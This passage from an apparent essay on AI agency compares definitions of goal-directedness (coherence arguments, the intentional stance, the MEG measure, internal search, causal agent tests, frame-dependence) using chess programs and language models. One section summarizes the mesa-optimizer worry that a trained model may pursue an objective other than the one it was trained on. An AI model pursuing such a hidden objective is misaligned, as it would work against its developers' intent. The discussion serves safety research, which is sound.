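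Training can make the connection permanent. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model reads two answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, then use reinforcement learning to train a chatbot to score well on it. The comparisons therefore end up shaping what the chatbot writes at its first attempt. The model ranks answers rather than states of the world, and developers choose the principles, but the same procedure would work with other comparisons.

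A more direct test would change the elicited ranking and see whether the model's behaviour changes with it. Mazeika and colleagues have done the first step by retraining a model so that its preferences matched those of a citizens' assembly. The change reduced political bias and carried over to new scenarios. Researchers could give the original and retrained models the same long task, such as managing a budget, without mentioning preferences in the prompt. If the retrained model's spending shifted towards the new ranking, the ranking would be guiding the search. Retraining alters other things too, so the researchers would need a control model, retrained just as heavily on questions unrelated to the budget.

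## How definitions of agency judge the cases

Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several alternatives to the working meaning of "goal-directed" used so far. These definitions conflict on some of the chess programs and language models described above. Much of this work responds to an older argument about whether consistency leads to goals.

### The dispute over coherence

*Coherence arguments* hold that anyone with inconsistent preferences will lose out by their own standards. Suppose a woman prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement. A trader can swap her apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple. She ends up with the apple she started with and three cents less. Some AI safety researchers went further and argued that a very capable AI will avoid such losses, so it will look like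 a maximizer of expected utility, and will therefore pursue goals.

Rohin Shah objected to the last step, because every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if a is what the system in fact does after h, and 0 otherwise.

The system gets 1 at every step, and nothing else it could do would get more, provided U stays at 0 after the first departure. Without that condition, a chess program that resigns on move 20 but has a move ready for any later position could do better by playing on, giving up one point and perhaps collecting 40 more over the rest of the game. With it, the construction fits a robot whose motors follow random numbers, a system that always picks the option labelled "A", and Shannon's evaluator, which gets a utility of 1 for returning whatever score the formula gives.

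The trick works because U can depend on the whole history. A utility function that depended only on fruit and money, with more money always better, could not explain paying three cents to get the same apple back. Shah accepts this, but sees no reason to assume that an AI's utility function would be limited in that way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that Shah's objection misses how the argument works in practice. Training usually grades a system on what happens later, and a system that goes round in circles gets poor grades. Evolution selects animals in much the same way. Training will therefore mostly produce systems that steer consistently, even if someone can invent a strange utility function for a system that doesn't.

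Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thinks this reply combines two claims: that the AI cares about outcomes, and that a highly competent AI that cares about outcomes will behave like a maximizer. Coherence arguments support only the second, so the first needs its own argument. Byrnes accepts that such arguments exist, including one from the way developers now train models on whether they reach the right result, but he doesn't think AIs will inevitably care about outcomes. He imagines a class of teenagers trading in a play stock market who don't care about their fake money and only want the prices to show funny numbers. They would leave easy profits unclaimed. Someone answered that these players would soon run out of money and leave the market to coherent traders. That may be true, but it doesn't show that an AI will care about anything comparable to money.

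Grace defends coherence as a pressure towards goals, not as a proof of them. She adds that the pressure acts on what is inside a system, regardless of what an observer could read into its behaviour. In her example, two couples sit in parked cars. One couple is happy there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars behave identically, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their conflict. She notes that the pressure evidently has limits, since hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent.

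All four positions are compatible with the claim that a bare ranker has no goal. On Shah's view, a ranker's consistency is not evidence that it has a goal. Yudkowsky's argument applies to anything that is graded by outcomes during training. AlphaZero's training grades the value output on how accurately it predicts results, so that output becomes more accurate, while the network and search together get better at winning. A ranker lacks what Byrnes's first claim describes, and an optimizer has to supply it. The pressure Grace describes requires conflicting preferences, and Shannon's formula has none. Even a ranker that put cherries above apples, apples above bananas and bananas above cherries would lose nothing, because it has no fruit to trade, and the three cents would be lost only if somebody traded on its rankings.

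### Goals as good predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a standard that avoids Shah's problem. People can predict a system from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as something that acts sensibly on its beliefs and desires. Dennett called the last method the *intentional stance*. According to the summary of his view in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

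Shannon's evaluator fails Dennett's test, because anyone who can add up the formula already knows what it will return. Stockfish passes, because hardly anyone can work out its next move by hand, but an observer can reliably predict that the move will be strong. Search over random scores also passes, since an observer could predict its moves fairly well by assuming that it wants to restrict its opponent's moves. No part of that program represents mobility, but on Dennett's view this doesn't matter.

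Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, objects that the stance works only for someone who already knows what goals a system is likely to have. We know this for chess engines, but not for a neural network with a trillion parameters. The language models that wrote no better for outcomes they ranked highly are a good example, since an observer who treated their rankings as goals would have expected them to write better for those outcomes.

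MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a number, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). The method has three steps:

1. Choose a decision d and a utility function U over things the decision might affect.
2. Work out how a system with that utility function would behave at each level of competence β, assuming nothing else about it. For a single decision, the probability of d is proportional to e^(β·E[U | d]), so β = 0 means choosing at random and a large β means almost always choosing the best option.
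3. Find the β that best predicts what the system really does, and measure how much better that prediction is than a random guess.

For a single decision with k options this gives

MEG = max over β of E[log P_β(d) − log(1/k)].

In one example, a mouse can go towards cheese or away from it. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a 50/50 prediction, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

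In the chess position with the defended pawn, the measure gives a higher score to the program that loses its queen than to the one that avoids the loss. White has 27 legal moves, so the maximum score is log 27 = 3.30. Let U be the material balance after Black's best reply. The two-ply program, which counts only material, picks at random among the 23 moves that tie for best and scores log(27/23) = 0.16. The one-ply program always takes the pawn and loses its queen, which is the single worst move by U, and scores the maximum of 3.30.

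There are two reasons for this odd result. First, a policy gets a low MEG score for reaching a goal that is hard to miss. In MacDermott and colleagues' simulated grid beside a cliff, for example, the best policy scored 37.8 when one square counted as the goal and 18.9 when four did. Second, a policy that reliably gets the worst result has the same MEG score as one that reliably gets the best. MacDermott and colleagues mention that adding a minus sign for policies that do worse than chance would fix this. A larger sample of positions would also help, because one value of β has to fit all of a program's choices, and the one-ply program doesn't usually play the worst move.

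The measure gives low scores to systems that favour an outcome only slightly. In the two-move tree, the program with random scores picks the more restrictive move two times in three and scores 0.06 out of a possible 0.69. Best-of-n sampling needs a different baseline, since almost any sensible text is very unlike random letters. Best-of-4 could score at most 0.64 against the generator's own distribution, and best-of-16 at most 1.84, the divergences calculated earlier.

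MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero for any utility function that the system's decisions can't affect. Shannon's evaluator therefore has zero MEG with respect to winning when it is run over a database of old games. But every deterministic system has the maximum MEG if the utility function can depend on the system's own outputs, which is Shah's construction again. MacDermott and colleagues therefore don't think it would be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

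### Search and other traits inside the system

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer by its internal structure instead. A system is an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within it. Their optimizer contains both the scoring and the search, so it is close to what the earlier sections call a composite system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer, rather than the cap, searched for a way to do so.

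By this definition, Shannon's complete program is an optimizer, but his evaluator isn't. Best-of-n sampling also qualifies, even if its ranker only counts words. Search over random scores qualifies too, but it is a peculiar case because it tends to bring about mobility, which isn't part of its explicit objective of random numbers and checkmate scores.

The definition is harder to apply to chess networks that play without external search. Leela's network looks ahead to some extent, but researchers can't yet tell whether it searches or matches patterns. If it searches, it is what Hubinger and colleagues call a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained model that is itself an optimizer. They warn that such a model's objective could differ from the one that guided its training. For example, a system trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red might head for red objects instead in a new maze with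 blue doors.

They admit it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. Ngo adds that "explicitly represented" is hard to apply even to people, because it is unclear what a human brain explicitly represents. He also thinks the definition should distinguish simple optimization procedures, such as the one that adjusts a network's parameters in training, from planners such as humans.

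Ngo's own account lists six traits, each a matter of degree:

- **Self-awareness:** the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- **Planning:** it considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones.
- **Consequentialism:** it chooses among plans by the value of their outcomes.
- **Scale:** its choice is sensitive to effects that are far away or far in the future.
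- **Coherence:** it is internally unified in carrying out the plan it judges best.
- **Flexibility:** it adapts its plans as circumstances change.

Ngo thinks a calculator probably has none of these traits, and the same seems true of a chess evaluator. The evaluator's ranking may be transitive, but that doesn't count as coherence in Ngo's sense, because the evaluator has no plan to carry out. A GPS navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent, since it reroutes drivers around traffic. Shannon's full program has planning, consequentialism, coherence and flexibility within a single game, but no self-awareness and almost no scale. The searchless chess network that wandered between winning plans is weak on coherence, although it plays far better than Shannon's program would. Ngo also sees no reason why one network must have all the traits, so a group of parts can have them jointly.

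### A chess rule that changes

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test, defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their example is a mouse on ice. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter makes the mouse slip three times out of four, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it should choose left. The test also distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, changes to the ice would stop affecting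 its choice, so the mouse cares about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

A similar experiment for chess is to make stalemate a win for the player who causes it. Stalemate occurs when the player to move is not in check but has no legal move, and under the ordinary rules it is a draw. Suppose White has a king on d6 and a pawn on e7, Black has only a king on e8, and it is White's turn. Under the ordinary rules, every White move leads to a draw. If the king moves to e6, Black is stalemated, and if it goes anywhere else, Black takes the pawn. Under the new rule, moving to e6 wins at once.

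If the organizers only announce the change, none of the chess programs adapts. But suppose a programmer also edits the few lines of code that score finished games, and leaves everything else alone:

- Shannon's evaluator returns the same scores as before and still doesn't choose anything.
- Shannon's program plays the king to e6, because its search reaches a position that now counts as a win. So does the program with random scores, and its habit of restricting the opponent would probably lead to more stalemates.
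- AlphaZero also plays it. Once a simulation tries the move and gets back +1, that move attracts most of the later visits. But the network still rates positions by the old rule, so AlphaZero would miss many opportunities beyond the reach of its search.
- The transformer trained on Stockfish's scores doesn't adapt, because it never consults that code. It would rate all six legal moves as roughly even. A programmer could add a check for stalemate, but the check would then be doing the adapting.

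A language model that reasons in writing could learn of the new rule from a sentence in its prompt. In the grid experiment, the model's moves changed when the goal or the walls changed. This suggests that it could also use a new rule, though perhaps not well.

If best-of-n sampling is used to choose among programs, and an update to a software library changes what some of them do, a verifier that runs every program will select different ones than before, but a reward model that only reads the code will select the same ones.

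Kenton and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with thermostats. If someone changed a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would not adapt, but its designers would have built a different one if they had known. They therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They also count reinforcement learning as an agent but not, in general, the frozen policy it produces. On this view, the searchless transformer isn't an agent, but the transformer together with its training might be.

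They also apply the test to a system that closely resembles a ranker joined to an optimizer. A *critic* scores each possible action by predicting its reward, and an *actor* uses the scores to choose an action. The critic's objective is to predict accurately, and the actor's is to get a high score from the critic. If the effects of the actions change, the critic corrects its scores, but the actor doesn't respond when the scores are held fixed, because it depends only on them. The analysis therefore finds two agents, neither of which has reward as its objective. But if the researcher leaves the scores out of the model and includes only actions, their effects and rewards, the analysis finds a single agent whose objective is reward.

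This is a problem for the claim that a ranker is never an agent, because a ranker that is still learning counts as one here. But it pursues accuracy, and only the actor and critic together pursue reward.

### The verdicts

The table applies each definition to the finished systems. The causal test assumes that nobody retrains the systems but that any rule code is up to date.

| Case | Intentional stance | Internal search | Six traits | Causal test | MEG |
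|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess evaluator alone | No | No | None | No | Zero for winning |
| Evaluator with minimax | Yes | Yes | Four, within one game | Yes, within its search | High when few moves are good |
| Minimax over random scores | Yes, for mobility | Yes, for the random scores | Fewer and weaker | Yes, within its search | Low for mobility |
| AlphaZero's network alone | No | Possibly in part | None | No | Zero for winning |
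| AlphaZero with search | Yes | Yes | Four, within one game | Yes, within its search | High for winning |
| Chess network that plays without search | Mostly | Possibly in part | Some, with weak coherence | No | High for winning |
| Best-of-n with a reward model | Slightly | Yes | Slight consequentialism | No | Rises with n |
| Language model that only compares outcomes | Disputed | Unclear | Few | No | Zero for the outcomes |
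| Language model that searches in writing | Yes | Probably | Most, on a small scale | Yes, if the prompt describes the change | High for the task |

Under every definition, a chess evaluator combined with a search has some kind of goal, but the evaluator alone does not have the goal of winning. The definitions differ most on the chess network that plays without search. Its moves are what one would expect from a player trying to win, so it does well on the intentional stance and MEG. It fails the causal test because its moves reflect what used to win.

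That network did better under the working meaning of "goal-directed". When someone removed a pawn so that a rook could escape, the network's preferred move changed. But removing a pawn changes the position, which is the network's input, and training had covered many similar positions. The new stalemate rule changes what a position leads to without changing the input. A system can therefore respond to many changes in the effects of its actions and still fail to respond to one that its input can't represent.

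Best-of-n with a reward model has the opposite profile to the searchless network. It clearly searches by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but it barely plans and doesn't detect when its answers stop having the effects that the reward model learned to predict.

### Behaviour or structure

Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, argued that goal-directedness should depend only on behaviour. People want the concept so they can predict whether a system will be safe and useful, which depends on what it does. If the definition depended on internal structure, two systems that always behaved identically could differ in how goal-directed they were, and knowing this difference would not help anyone predict what either system would do.

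Ngo answered with the example of AlphaGo. The full program searches through many possible games and picks moves that do well in a lot of them. Its value network is still very good at Go without the tree search, but it doesn't search through games. An observer would find it hard to tell from their moves that the two work differently. Yet knowing this would make it easier to predict what each would do in positions that nobody had seen it play.

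Shimi came to think that he and Ngo disagreed less than it had seemed. Both think behaviour is what matters, but Ngo thinks nobody can infer goals from it without assumptions about a system's internals. Shimi still hoped to get further with behaviour alone. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, he says he wants to know what range of behaviour to expect from a goal-directed system, and points out that even a purely structural definition would restrict that range. Another participant objected that people are goal-directed too, and that anyone building an AI to do what people want needs an account of wanting that works for humans.

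The chess results mostly support Ngo's method. Leela's value-only player was nearly as strong as AlphaZero with search, so match results would show little about which of them looked further ahead. If the rules changed to make stalemate a win and White could force one in four moves, the searching program would be much more likely to find it. But that is also a difference in behaviour, as Shimi would expect. Knowing a system's structure is useful because it lets us predict what the system would do in situations nobody has tried.

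Looking inside has problems of its own. Xu (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, looks for a definition that is easier to compute and tests it in small simulated environments. Part of the work trains a classifier to recognize goal-directed networks from their activations, using as examples networks that learned from sparse signals and from dense ones. (A chess program that learns only from final results has a sparse signal.)

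Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that different networks can implement the same goal in entirely different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier trained to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned did no better than chance. They also object that part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse might look for cheese while representing it only as something yellow.

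This experiment is weak evidence about goals. The networks only sorted points into two groups, so they had no goals to find, and the classifier was given raw parameters instead of activations. The grid experiment recovered most of the map from activations. But recovering a map is easier than establishing that the model uses it to pursue a goal, so the experiments don't answer the objection that goals may leave no common trace inside different systems.

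### Where the observer draws the boundary

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent depends on choices the observer makes first. They start from four conditions that an agent must meet. It has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a further choice, and they call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

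Whether a stick counts as part of the person using it depends on where the observer draws the boundary. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can have that as its goal, unless the observer has a principle that rules out such trivial goals. Whether a fixed policy that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive depends on whether adaptation requires a change of policy or just a change of output. The choice between these two meanings of adaptation also affects the causal test. A language model whose prompt describes the stalemate rule changes its move, but its parameters stay the same. Whether the chess programs pass the test depends on whether editing the rule code counts as giving them new information or as rebuilding them.

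Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their verdicts depend on which variables a model includes. MacDermott and colleagues think the verdicts depend too heavily on this choice. They describe a mouse that Kenton and colleagues' method classifies as an agent in one diagram but not in another, although the two diagrams represent essentially the same causal facts. MacDermott and colleagues' own measure gives the same answer for both diagrams, but it also depends on the choice of variables.

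An observer can draw the boundary of a possible agent in AlphaZero in at least four places. If the boundary goes around the network during training, the network's actions are its scores and its aim is accuracy. If it goes around the search, the network is part of the surroundings and the search aims at high scores. A boundary around both encloses a player that aims to win. One that also includes the training run encloses a system that produces better and better players.

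Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They point out that even the mouse's goal is uncertain. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and a simple grid gives no way to tell which. The number of possibilities grows when a second mouse is after the same cheese, because each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. They would rather watch how systems behave in realistic simulations with other agents, though they don't reject such measures altogether.

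If they are right, there is no single correct boundary with the goal inside it, and "the goal belongs to the composite system" may look like a remark about where somebody chose to draw a line. It would also follow that "the ranker is not an agent" is incomplete until someone specifies the goal, since a critic in training can count as an agent that aims at accuracy.

But the claim about rankers doesn't need a single correct boundary. Observers in different reference frames disagree about a car's speed but agree about whether it hits another car. Similarly, the results of exchanging parts are the same for every observer. Shannon's evaluator can't play a game without its master program, and if a programmer changes the choice rule to take the lowest value, the program gives away its queen. To find a system that pursues winning, an observer has to include something that chooses moves within the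 boundary, because unused scores don't affect the result. Frame-dependence is therefore a more careful version of the composite view, stated as a claim about which boundaries can enclose a given goal.

Abel and colleagues call these choices "arbitrary", which also seems too strong. They themselves suggest that observers might select frames by how well the frames predict or explain, and some do much better than others by that standard. They present their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) suggests another way to choose a frame, using interventions to separate the appearance of a goal from mechanisms that store and stabilize information about it.

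The choice of boundary can have practical consequences. A chess site that wants to stop people from copying an engine's moves has to draw the boundary around both the engine and the cheating player, because inspecting the engine alone would reveal nothing wrong.
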